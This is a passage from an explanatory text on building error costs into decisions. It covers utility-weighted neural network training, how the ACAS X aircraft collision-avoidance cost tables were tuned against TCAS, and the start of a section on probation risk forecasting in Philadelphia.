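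The penalty does not depend on the recorded label yᵢ, so it pulls the network towards conditions for which its current diagnosis has high utility. Suppose the data contain many patients with identical test results, of whom 50% are healthy, 30% mildly ill and 20% severely ill, and the network is flexible enough to give them any probabilities. Ordinary training would arrive at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With the penalty and a diagnosis of "mild", the loss is lowest at about 0.41, 0.42 and 0.17. The diagnosis stays the same, but the probabilities no longer match the frequencies, so a doctor should not read them as risks.

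The outcome can also depend on where training starts. If the network were already diagnosing these patients as healthy, the penalty would pull the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. At those values "healthy" has the highest expected utility, so the network would keep making the worse diagnosis.

Taking the logarithm is another departure from expected utility. A hospital that adds up utilities would prefer expected utilities of 1.9 and 0.1 for two patients (a total of 2.0) to 0.9 for each (1.8). A sum of logarithms favours the second pair because it depends on the product, which is 0.19 for the first pair and 0.81 for the second. The utility table doesn't encode this preference for avoiding very bad outcomes for individuals, though it may be attractive in medicine.

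### Simulated patients and mislabelled digits

For the diabetes experiment, Cobb and colleagues simulated 150 training patients with three blood test results each and deliberately gave some of them the wrong diagnosis. They compared three versions of a small network with 20 hidden units: one trained with the standard loss, one with a loss that counted ill patients twice as heavily as healthy ones, and one with the added penalty. All three used the utility table when making a diagnosis.

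None of the three networks tended to call ill patients healthy, which suggests that applying the utility table at the decision stage was the main safeguard against this error. The networks differed in how they diagnosed healthy patients. The weighted network often diagnosed them as mildly ill and assigned a high probability to good health only when the test results were extreme. The network with the penalty achieved the highest utility on new patients, followed by the standard network and then the weighted one.

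The argument against weighting is that a utility function should express how bad an error is, but weighting the loss also changes the probabilities the network learns. The ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded labels, so it encodes an assumption about how those labels arise, including how often they are wrong. Doubling a class's weight has the same effect as entering each of its patients twice. Suppose that among healthy patients with certain test results, 30% have "mild" recorded by mistake. A standard network would learn a probability of 0.30 for mild, while a network that counts mild cases twice would learn 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 0.46.

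This example also shows a problem with the comparison, which counts the costs twice for the weighted network, once in training and once in the cost table. If the choice is between healthy and mild, the table sets the threshold for "mild" at 40/90, or 0.44. Only the weighted network's output exceeds this threshold, and only because of the double counting. A fairer test would have converted that network's outputs back to ordinary probabilities before applying the table. The experiment therefore shows that weighting and a utility table combine badly, but it is weaker evidence that weighting fails when used alone.

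The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave priority to 3 and 8, which are easy to confuse. A correct label had a utility of 1.0. Wrongly labelling a digit as 3 or 8 had a utility of 0.3, and any other error had a utility of 0. The researchers trained networks of several sizes on 2,500 images and tested them on 10,000 correctly labelled images. They repeated each run with ten random seeds. They also replaced some of the training labels with random digits.

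With clean labels, all three methods achieved similar utility. When half of the labels were random, the network with the penalty did best and the weighted network did worse than the standard one. The gaps were smaller when 10% or 25% were random.

The penalty's resistance to bad labels may have little to do with unequal costs. If every correct answer has a utility of 1 and every error 0, the penalty becomes −log p(hᵢ), so the network trains on its own answer alongside the recorded one. Random replacement sometimes picks the right digit, so about 55% of the labels were still correct in the noisiest data, and the network's own answer would often have been better than the recorded one. In the example above, the penalty lowers the probability of "mild" from 0.30 to 0.21, closer to the truth. The experiment did not include a control network with equal utilities, which would have separated the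 two effects.

### Pedestrians, cars and sky

In the third experiment, Cobb and colleagues trained SegNet-Basic, a network with about 5.5 million parameters, to assign every pixel in an image to one of 12 classes, such as road, tree or pedestrian. They used dashboard camera images from the CamVid dataset, 367 for training and 233 for testing.

A correct label had a utility of 0.8. A wrong label had a utility of 0.4 if the network chose car, pedestrian or cyclist, 0 if it chose sky or building, and 0.2 otherwise. Labelling a pedestrian as road therefore loses 0.6, and labelling road as a pedestrian loses 0.4. The first loss is only 1.5 times the second, although the stated aim was to protect people on the street.

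The table below gives the average utility when the network picks the most likely label and when it picks the label with the highest expected utility. The last two columns show the second method's *overlap*, which is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotators assigned to a class, divided by the number that either assigned to it.

| Training | Utility, likeliest label | Utility, best label | Car overlap | Pedestrian overlap |
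|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.619 | 0.676 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Weighted classes | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Added penalty | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

For the standard network, using the utility table to choose labels raised utility by 0.057. Also using the table as a penalty in training added another 0.009, so about 86% of the total gain came from the decision stage, which required no new training. Utility was only 0.003 higher with the penalty than with class weights, and the paper gives no range over repeated runs for this experiment. The penalty added more, 0.033, when the network picked the most likely label, so the two uses of the table are partly substitutes.

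The utility figures are hard to interpret. The standard network labelled 81.1% of pixels correctly when it picked the likeliest label. At 0.8 per correct pixel, those pixels alone would give a utility of 0.649, more than the 0.619 reported for all pixels. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. Either the two figures cover different pixels, or the utility is the network's own expectation rather than a score against the true labels. In the second case, choosing the label with the highest expected utility would automatically raise the figure, and a network could score better just by becoming more confident.

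The penalty brought a clearer improvement in the overlap figures, which do use the true labels. Pedestrian overlap roughly doubled, while overlap for roads, pavements and trees hardly changed. But a pedestrian overlap of 0.13 is very low, and it could come from two quite different networks. A network that found every pedestrian pixel and added nearly seven false ones for each would score 0.13, and so would one that raised no false alarms and missed 87% of pedestrian pixels. Overlap counts both errors equally, although the utility function was meant to distinguish between them.

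The table also makes false alarms more likely where the network is unsure what a pixel shows. Choosing "pedestrian" has a utility of at least 0.4 whatever the pixel shows, while choosing "road" has an expected utility that high only if the probability of road is at least one third. The network will therefore give a high-priority label to a pixel that could be almost anything, even if no person or vehicle is likely to be there. This may partly explain why the standard network's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.1% when it used the table. Whether a car should brake for such pixels is a separate decision with its own costs.

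### Adding a constant changes the result

Elkan showed that adding the same number to every utility leaves the best decision unchanged. However, it changes training with the penalty, because the logarithm depends on the ratios between utilities. In the diabetes table, a diagnosis of "mild" is worth 2.0 if correct and 1.2 if the patient is healthy, a ratio of 1.67. Adding 10 to every entry makes these values 12.0 and 11.2, a ratio of 1.07. For the group of identical patients above, the loss is then lowest at probabilities of about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, almost the same as without the penalty. Two hospitals with identical preferences could therefore train different networks because they chose different zero points for their utility scales.

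Lacoste-Julien and colleagues had noticed this in 2011 and treated the constant as a setting that moves the method between standard training, when it is very large, and training that depends strongly on the costs. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) recommends setting the lowest utility to zero, which gives the strongest effect. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number then no longer matters. The lowest value in both the diabetes table and the road table is 0.

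The recommendation removes the ambiguity but creates a problem for rare disasters. If one very unlikely error costs £1,000 and all the others cost £100 or less, setting the worst outcome to zero gives every other outcome a utility between 900 and 1,000. The ratios between these utilities are close to 1, so the differences barely affect training. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues point out that outliers can have this effect. For forecasts of a quantity, such as an engine's remaining life, the loss may have no maximum at all. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues suggest setting the zero point at a high percentile of the losses seen in practice, such as the 90th, or passing the loss through a decaying exponential. Both methods are workable, but they compress or distort the largest losses, which in safety work are often the reason for having a utility function.

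### Better approximations and later corrections

A more accurate approximation may help more than a penalty does. In their original experiments, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues simulated 100 small classification problems with 15 training points each and scored each method from 0 (the best possible decisions) to 1 (the worst). With a cost ratio of about five, taking the costs into account improved a standard approximation's score from 0.0099 to 0.0084. With a ratio of 20, where one would expect a larger benefit, the score barely changed, from 0.1891 to 0.1890. *Expectation propagation*, a more accurate general-purpose approximation that ignores the costs, scored 0.0011 at the lower ratio and 0.0033 at the higher one.

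*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) adds the utility function to expectation propagation, a method that replaces each data point's contribution to the posterior with a simple curve and refines these curves one at a time. The utility function gets a curve of its own. In a reactor example like the one above, this was the only one of four methods that shut the plant down. In simulated classification problems, however, including the utility made no significant difference. Both versions of expectation propagation beat both versions of the more common variational method by a factor of at least 47 in every setting. Morais and Pillow call the gains across this literature, including those for neural networks, situational and modest.

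Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, object that building the utility into training means retraining for every new utility function. They also find it "conceptually unappealing" to revise a posterior because someone's preferences have changed, when neither the data nor the prior beliefs have. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) draws a related distinction between posteriors that express beliefs about uncertain outcomes and posteriors that are really randomized decision rules. A posterior multiplied by utilities fits the second description better.

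Vadera and colleagues keep the original network unchanged and train a second one, on unlabelled inputs, to correct its predictions. The second network is trained to favour conditions in which the chosen decision has high utility, while staying close to the original probabilities. It makes each prediction in a single pass, whereas dropout needs many. This matters for a car processing a stream of images.

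They tested the correction in four settings:

- On simulated data in which a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm, the correction lowered the average cost slightly for three different approximations, for example from 0.019 to 0.016. The variation between runs was much larger than these gains.
- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the system could refer an image to an expert for a fee. The correction lowered the total cost at every fee they tried.
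- With 30–70% of training labels corrupted, it matched the other cost-aware methods at low levels of noise and beat them at moderate levels. At the highest levels every method did badly.
- On the CamVid street scenes, it had higher overlap for cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the other methods, including the one from 2018.

The correction has no new labels to learn from, so it is not obvious why it should help. For the patient with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ideal correction multiplies each probability by the utility of diagnosing "mild" and rescales the results to about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. The best diagnosis is still "mild", the same as from applying the table to the original probabilities. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training. In the referral test, for example, the second network learned from ten randomly rotated copies of every image.

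### The case for applying costs after training

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against putting error costs into training. The researchers trained image classifiers for a user who cares 99 times as much about one class as about any other. They trained one classifier with this weighting in its loss and another without it, then adjusted the second classifier's probabilities to reflect the user's preferences. They judged both by the weighted criteria and repeated each run five times.

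| Priority class | Weighted loss: costs in training | Weighted loss: costs afterwards | Utility: costs in training | Utility: costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung (chest X-rays) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart (chest X-rays) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

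Adding the costs afterwards gave a lower (better) average loss in every test and an equal or higher average utility. The differences in utility were small because a better probability often leads to the same decision.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of a loss function. It determines how a classifier turns what it has learned into an answer, and how much the loss falls when the classifier learns more. A weight of 99 produces the right answers but weakens the incentive to learn. With that weight, the best output is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. Learning to distinguish these two patients therefore changes the output very little, and over most of the range such learning barely reduces the loss.

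The costs still have to be applied at some stage, since weighted training clearly beat an unweighted classifier whose probabilities nobody had adjusted. The study tested only class weights, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from the penalty that Cobb and colleagues added, especially for small networks or badly labelled data. But after its results, we can no longer make the usual assumption that training a system on a preference makes it serve that preference better. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, from 2026, still starts from that assumption. It gives each training example its own cost and compares weighting by cost with other approaches, such as showing the costliest examples more often.

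Keeping the costs separate from training also has practical advantages. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) notes that designers may not know the costs at training time and that some models are too expensive to retrain. Applying the costs afterwards still depends on good calibration, which *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) proposes measuring for a particular utility function. Such a check on the street scenes would compare the network's expected utility with the utility its labels achieved, and would show whether the reported gains were real.

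## Aircraft collision avoidance: costs tuned until pilots and regulators accept the alerts

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and tells them to climb or descend. The version in general use, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows a large set of hand-written rules. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses an explicit list of costs and gives the advice with the lowest expected cost. The costs are separate from the model of how aircraft move, much as Autor and colleagues kept error costs out of training. But a single decision threshold isn't enough for collision avoidance, because the system decides again every second and each decision changes the options that remain.

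Engineers measure the safety of both systems by counting *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten such events is an actual collision.

### Rules that hide a trade-off

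The United States made collision avoidance systems compulsory on large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, which killed 144 and 82 people. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance are both below set limits, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction about vertical speed. It compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react, and generally picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest instruction in that direction that gives enough room. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft should pass at least 400 feet below the other. Stopping the climb would leave too little room, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so TCAS issues that instruction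 rather than one to descend at 2,500.

The limits in these rules trade collisions against needless alerts, but the rules don't specify how many needless alerts the designers would tolerate to prevent one collision. Castle (2014), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the example of cutting a time limit from 40 to 35 seconds. Pilots would get fewer alerts but have less time to respond to the remaining ones.

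The rules are also hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest revision of TCAS took nearly six years although it contained few changes. It also reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in US monitoring data came during normal operations. About half came when two aircraft were legally and safely passing 500 feet apart vertically under visual rules. Pilots approaching closely spaced parallel runways get so many alerts that they often switch the advisories off, according to *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013). Needless alerts can therefore reduce safety as well as distract pilots.

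Straight-line projection also fails when people do something unexpected. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that reversing the second crew's advisory to a climb would have prevented the accident, but the rules did not allow it.

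### When an alert is worth its cost

In a report for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the method behind ACAS X, Kochenderfer (2011) printed these costs for a simplified research version:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening (a faster climb or descent) | 0.009 |
| Reversal (from climb to descend, or the opposite) | 0.01 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

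The last entry is a small reward that encourages the system to end an alert once the danger has passed.

One near mid-air collision has the same cost as 100 alerts. Unlike the false-alarm costs in the hospital examples, the alert cost applies even when the alert is necessary. Suppose the system had only one chance to act and the small reward for silence were zero. Let p be the probability of a near mid-air collision without an alert, and q the probability with one.

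Cost of silence = p

Cost of alert = 0.01 + q

An alert is worthwhile when it would cut the collision risk by more than one percentage point (p − q > 0.01). If a climb would cut the risk from 3% to 0.5%, the expected cost is 0.015 with an alert and 0.030 without one, so the system should alert. If the climb would cut the risk from 1.2% to 0.4%, the expected cost is 0.014 with an alert and 0.012 without one, so the system should stay silent.

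The system decides whether to alert based on how much an alert would reduce the risk, which can produce odd-looking behaviour. Kochenderfer's simplified model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. In the last five seconds before a collision, an alert can't change the probability of collision (p = q), so the system doesn't issue one even if a collision is certain. Some real pilots respond faster, so the engineers changed the pilot model in later versions to allow for a range of delays, which makes a late alert worth trying.

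### The value of waiting one more second

The one-step comparison leaves out the option of alerting later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another aircraft is approaching at nearly the same altitude and the risk is 20% if nobody acts. An immediate climb would lower it to 2%, so alerting now costs 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. If the system waits a few seconds, there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft drifts clear and no alert is needed. Otherwise, the risk without an alert rises to two-thirds, but by then it is obvious which way to go, and an alert would lower the risk to 3%, at a cost of 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04.

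Cost of waiting = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012

Waiting is better, even though the current risk is far above 1%. A system that alerted as soon as the risk crossed a fixed threshold would alert too early here and might choose the wrong direction.

ACAS X makes this comparison for every situation it might encounter. The engineers describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. In Kochenderfer's version it has these parts:

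- **States.** Five variables describe a situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds left until they are closest horizontally, and the current advisory with the time until the pilot responds to it. Dividing each variable into steps gives 8.7 million states.
- **Actions.** The system can stay silent, tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or strengthen or reverse an earlier instruction.
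- **Motion.** Both aircraft accelerate up or down at random, following a bell curve, until a pilot responds to an advisory. The pilot takes five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three to respond to a later one.

*Dynamic programming* then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known. For each state s and action a, it computes

J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [lowest J available in s′]

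where C is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that the next state, one second later, is s′. The lowest cost in each later state is already known, so the calculation never has to list the possible flight paths one by one. It took Kochenderfer less than a minute on a single processor. The result is a lookup table of 263 megabytes that gives the expected cost of every action in every state.

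The expected costs of different actions can be close. Fifteen seconds into one simulated encounter, with the other aircraft climbing, the expected cost was 0.012 for ordering a descent, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for ordering a climb. The alert accounted for 0.010 of the descent's cost. The cost of no alert was similar because it included the likely cost of having to alert later. The system ordered a descent and strengthened it eight seconds later when the other aircraft levelled off, and the two passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS ordered a climb and reversed it ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed only 94 feet apart vertically.

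Because waiting is an option, the optimized table often delays the alert when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, until it is clearer which one will end up higher. This result surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years.

### Acting on an uncertain position

The table assumes that the state is known, but sensors measure it imperfectly. TCAS works from a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position. ACAS X keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each, and averages the costs in the table. Suppose it is unsure how high the other aircraft is:

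| Other aircraft | Probability | Cost of silence | Cost of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet above | 0.6 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 100 feet above | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Average | | 0.020 | 0.012 |

With these invented costs, a system that considered only the likelier position would stay silent. The average favours a descent.

The method is an approximation because it assumes that all uncertainty about the current position will disappear within a second. It works badly when some actions reveal much more than others, such as when a robot must move to see around a corner. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, expect little harm from this in aviation, because climbing or descending barely affects what the sensors detect. The method can still make waiting look slightly better than it is, because the position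 may be no clearer a second later.

### Costs as settings

Kochenderfer says he chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", and they make little sense as estimates of harm. If one near mid-air collision in ten were a real collision and the others did no damage, these costs would make a collision as bad as 1,000 alerts. Few people would accept the loss of an airliner to spare pilots 1,000 instructions to climb or descend. Needless alerts can also be dangerous indirectly, by sending an aircraft towards a third one or teaching pilots to ignore the system, but nobody derived the alert cost of 0.01 from those dangers.

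The 2010 report had already suggested that designers, who may find it hard to think about relative costs, could instead try many alert costs, simulate each resulting system, and pick the one that meets the required level of safety. Kochenderfer drew the results as a *safety curve*, which plots the share of encounters that end safely against the share that produce an alert. A regulator can then choose a point on the curve without discussing the alert cost that produced it.

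His simulations, which use a traffic model built from nine months of US radar data, show the setting's effect. The "robust" versions in the table guard against errors in the motion model by assuming the worst of three levels of random acceleration. The simulated encounters were deliberately dangerous, so the rates are far higher than in normal traffic.

| System | Alert cost | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts per 10,000 encounters |
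|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | none stated | 113 | 9,290 |
| Standard version | 0.01 | 8.8 | 9,320 |
| Robust version | 0.01 | 3.0 | 9,630 |
| Robust version | 0.10 | 29 | 8,310 |

Raising the alert cost of the robust version from 0.01 to 0.10 avoids 1,320 alerts and adds 26 near mid-air collisions, or about 51 alerts avoided for each one added. The change is worthwhile if a near mid-air collision is as bad as 10 alerts, but not if it is as bad as 100. Those are the ratios set by the higher and lower alert costs, so each version is the better choice under its own ratio. Both were much safer than TCAS, so a regulator who only wanted to match the safety of TCAS could accept either.

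### Fifteen months of changes

Holland and colleagues describe how a team tuned the airliner version in nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round, the team ran the system on millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones from 21 busy US terminal areas, and compared it with TCAS on collision risk, disruption to air traffic, and how likely pilots were to trust the advice. The team then ranked the faults, found the costs that controlled them, and changed those costs or added new ones.

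Reversals were the clearest problem, with the first version producing nearly five times as many as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The table was computed on the assumption that a pilot could follow each new instruction, but a real crew would have heard a stream of contradictory commands. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. Together with other changes, this brought reversals to about two-thirds below the TCAS level. Holland and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the higher reversal costs on collision risk or on the total number of alerts, but they report that all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS.

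Taken literally, an infinite cost means that a second reversal is worse than any number of collisions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory does not allow such a value, because even a tiny chance of the infinitely bad outcome would outweigh everything else. The infinite cost is really a rule, like the many in TCAS, written as a cost. The rule is probably sensible, since a confused crew may not follow any instruction. But Überlingen is a reminder that changing the advice can also be the only way to avoid a collision, and one permitted reversal may not always be enough.

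The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS overall but issued more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt traffic most. To reduce these, the team also raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost that grows with the gap between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the instructed one. Many of the climb and descend instructions then became instructions to level off, which the pilots often intended to do anyway.

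### Searching for better settings automatically

A person can't easily predict the effect of changing several costs at once. By 2014, according to Castle, a computer was doing most of the search for settings. It proposed settings, built a new table in about five minutes, and tested it in about twenty minutes of simulation. Once a week, analysts reviewed the best candidates, said which they preferred, and updated the objective guiding the search.

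Smith explains how such a search works in his thesis on parallel runways. Testing each combination of settings took 100,000 simulated approaches, so he could not try them all. He reduced eight candidate settings to the five that mattered most, including the cost of an alert, and tested 40 combinations spread evenly over the possible values. He used the results to build a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that predicts how well untested settings will perform and how uncertain each prediction is. He then ran another 80 tests, each time choosing the combination with the largest expected improvement and updating the model with the result.

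The search needs a single score to minimize, and Smith used

Score = 0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × nuisance alert rate

The *risk ratio* is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it. The *nuisance alert rate* is the share of harmless encounters that trigger an alert. Smith tried several pairs of weights and checked his choice against his own manual ranking of the results.

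This score is a second utility function with its own implied cost ratio. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 approaches would end in a near mid-air collision without any system. One more such event raises the score by 0.95/1,000, and one more needless alert raises it by 0.05/99,000, so the event counts as much as 1,881 alerts. If 5,000 of the approaches were dangerous, the same weights would make the event count as much as 361 alerts. Smith deliberately filled his test set with pilot errors, which makes the ratio lower than it would be for ordinary traffic. Reusing the weights on a set with a different share of dangerous approaches would unintentionally change the ratio.

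### Results against TCAS

Holland and colleagues compare the ninth version with TCAS as follows:

| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Collision risk | −59% |
| All alerts | −59% |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | −28% |
| Reversals | −65% |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | −53% |
| Strengthenings | +6% |

Elsewhere, the same paper reports a 50% reduction in all alerts and a 68% reduction in reversals. Alerts fell by 52% at Atlanta and Boston, 43% at Seattle and 67% at Portland, Oregon. Strengthenings rose because the system starts with gentle advice and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a strong instruction and relaxes it later.

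ACAS X has a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would occur without either system, about 15 occur with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS. More than half of those that occur with ACAS X result from its own advice, in encounters that would have ended safely without it.

The alert figures probably make ACAS X look somewhat better than it is. The recorded encounters came from a programme that monitors TCAS alerts, so they are a poor guide to how often ACAS X would alert when TCAS does not. The team also tuned the system on the same recordings they used to measure it, but this bias is likely to be small because there were so many recordings and only a few dozen settings.

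Later figures showed a smaller advantage. In Castle's chart, which also counts parallel approaches, military aircraft and formation flights, the version used for the 2013 flight test produced 30% fewer alerts than TCAS. Run 11, apparently the first version tuned to allow for altimeter errors, produced only 15% fewer. The next run produced 33% fewer with the same type of surveillance as TCAS, and 39% fewer with satellite-based position reports. The size of the advantage depends on which flights are included and which safety problems the engineers have fixed.

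### Does tuning get utility theory backwards?

The ACAS X team adjusted the costs until they found the system's behaviour acceptable, whereas in the textbook account people first decide how bad each outcome is and then calculate what to do. A critic can fairly object that costs chosen this way don't justify the behaviour, because calling the table "optimal" then means only that it minimizes costs chosen to produce that behaviour.

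The usual reply is that utilities have always been inferred from choices. Savage derived them from a person's preferences among acts, and Vickers and Elkin infer a doctor's cost ratio from the risk at which she would do a biopsy. Analysts provide the same kind of evidence when they choose between two simulated systems. They also judge events they understand, such as a crew hearing ten contradictory commands, instead of having to interpret a number like 0.009.

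Optimizing the table also ensures that, as far as the model of flight is accurate, no other system can produce both fewer near mid-air collisions and fewer alerts. If the table minimizes near mid-air collisions plus a fixed, positive cost for each alert, a system with fewer of both would have a total cost below the minimum, which is impossible. Tuning the alert cost selects one of the systems with this property. Adjusting the rules in TCAS offers no such assurance, and a change can easily make both errors more common.

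Even given that reply, the costs can't be read as statements of value, because the engineers tune the model of the world along with them. Kochenderfer found that assuming more random motion produced more alerts and fewer near mid-air collisions, much as lowering the cost of an alert does. Castle lists the assumed motion among the settings the automatic search can change. Smith varied the horizontal size of the table's collision zone from 200 to 400 feet but scored the results by the official 500 feet. Many combinations of assumptions and costs could produce nearly the same behaviour, so no one can infer from the alert cost how the FAA values a collision.

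The team judged ACAS X's results largely by comparing them with those of TCAS. Holland and colleagues state that ACAS X had to do at least as well on every measure, although they accepted 6% more strengthenings. This standard is easy to defend to pilots and regulators who are used to TCAS, but it leaves open whether TCAS struck the right balance. Katz and colleagues note that the balance has to satisfy several groups, including the FAA, manufacturers and pilots' associations, and that researchers have developed methods for inferring it from those groups' choices.

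### Testing a table with millions of entries

No engineer can judge whether the advice is sensible in each of 8.7 million states. Real accidents are also too rare to test it. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so at that rate there would be one collision about every nine years, far too few to check a claimed reduction of 59%.

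Developers therefore rely mostly on simulation, and the results depend on how they assume pilots and aircraft will behave. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a system optimized for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when real pilots' responses vary. Kochenderfer also tested wrong assumptions about aircraft motion. He built a table for one level of random acceleration, then simulated encounters at levels from zero to almost twice that. The table did worse when the levels differed, but it did better than TCAS at every level tested.

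Engineers also search for rare failures that average results can hide. In traditional *stress testing*, they make encounters harder by hand, for example with steeper climbs or sharper turns. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning algorithm controls the simulated surroundings and is rewarded for finding the most likely sequence of events that leads to a near mid-air collision. Katz and colleagues name collision avoidance as one of the first uses of this technique. It can reveal faults that don't appear in millions of random encounters, but a search that finds no faults doesn't prove that none exist.

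Formal methods can prove that a statement holds in every case that meets a set of assumptions. Researchers have applied several kinds to collision avoidance, including mathematical models that combine continuous flight with discrete instructions. Other researchers trained neural networks to imitate the large tables in less memory, then used software to verify the networks. They can check, for example, that the network always advises climbing when both aircraft are level and the other aircraft is below. Such a proof covers sensor readings that the simulations missed. It can't show that the assumptions about pilots are right, or that the designers chose a good trade-off between alerts and collisions.

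Flight tests revealed problems that had not appeared in the simulations. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters during two major tests of the airliner version, ACAS Xa, and their comments led to changes in the alerts. Ordinary airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months. This trial showed that the software for tracking other aircraft and the milder "traffic" warnings that come before an instruction needed adjustment.

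### Certification and use

By October 2025, ACAS Xa had the standards it needed for use on airliners. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe had published its technical requirements (DO-385A in the United States), and the FAA had issued TSO-C219, an order on how to build compliant equipment. The rules still required TCAS on large aircraft, and Katz and colleagues expect it to remain in service well after ACAS X arrives, so the two systems have to coordinate. When both aircraft have a system, one selects its maneuver first and sends the other an instruction not to climb or not to descend. ACAS X applies that instruction by attaching a very large cost to the forbidden direction.

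Manufacturers receive the finished table and the accompanying code, so they don't need to choose the main costs. They need separate approval to install the equipment on each type of aircraft. Regulators judge the complete system by its performance in tests, and the process doesn't require anyone to show that an alert is really one-hundredth as bad as a near mid-air collision.

The versions for other aircraft matter because most of the remaining risk lies outside airliners. In the United States, private and other general aviation aircraft collide about once every 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jet airliners. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS worked as intended in that collision and cite the accident as a reason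 to complete ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters.

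## Probation and custody forecasts: officials choose how many false alarms one missed crime is worth

Probation departments and police forces use forecasts of future crime to decide how closely to supervise people, or whether to prosecute them. A false negative is a missed serious offender, and a false positive is someone wrongly marked as dangerous. In Philadelphia and in Durham, England, officials decided how much worse a false negative was than a false positive, but people other than those officials bore most of the consequences of both errors.

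### What a high-risk label led to

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer handled 150 to 200 of them. In 2005 the department asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of these people would kill. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes a model that predicted whether a person would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. People labelled high risk could enter a special unit, where each officer had fewer than 20 cases and could offer therapy and help with health, literacy and work.

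From 2009 the department made a broader forecast for every new case, using three categories described in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012). "High risk" meant the person was predicted to commit a serious offence within two years, such as murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. "Moderate risk" meant only lesser offences, and "low risk" meant none. The label determined how closely the department supervised the person, and managers told staff to follow it even when they strongly disagreed.

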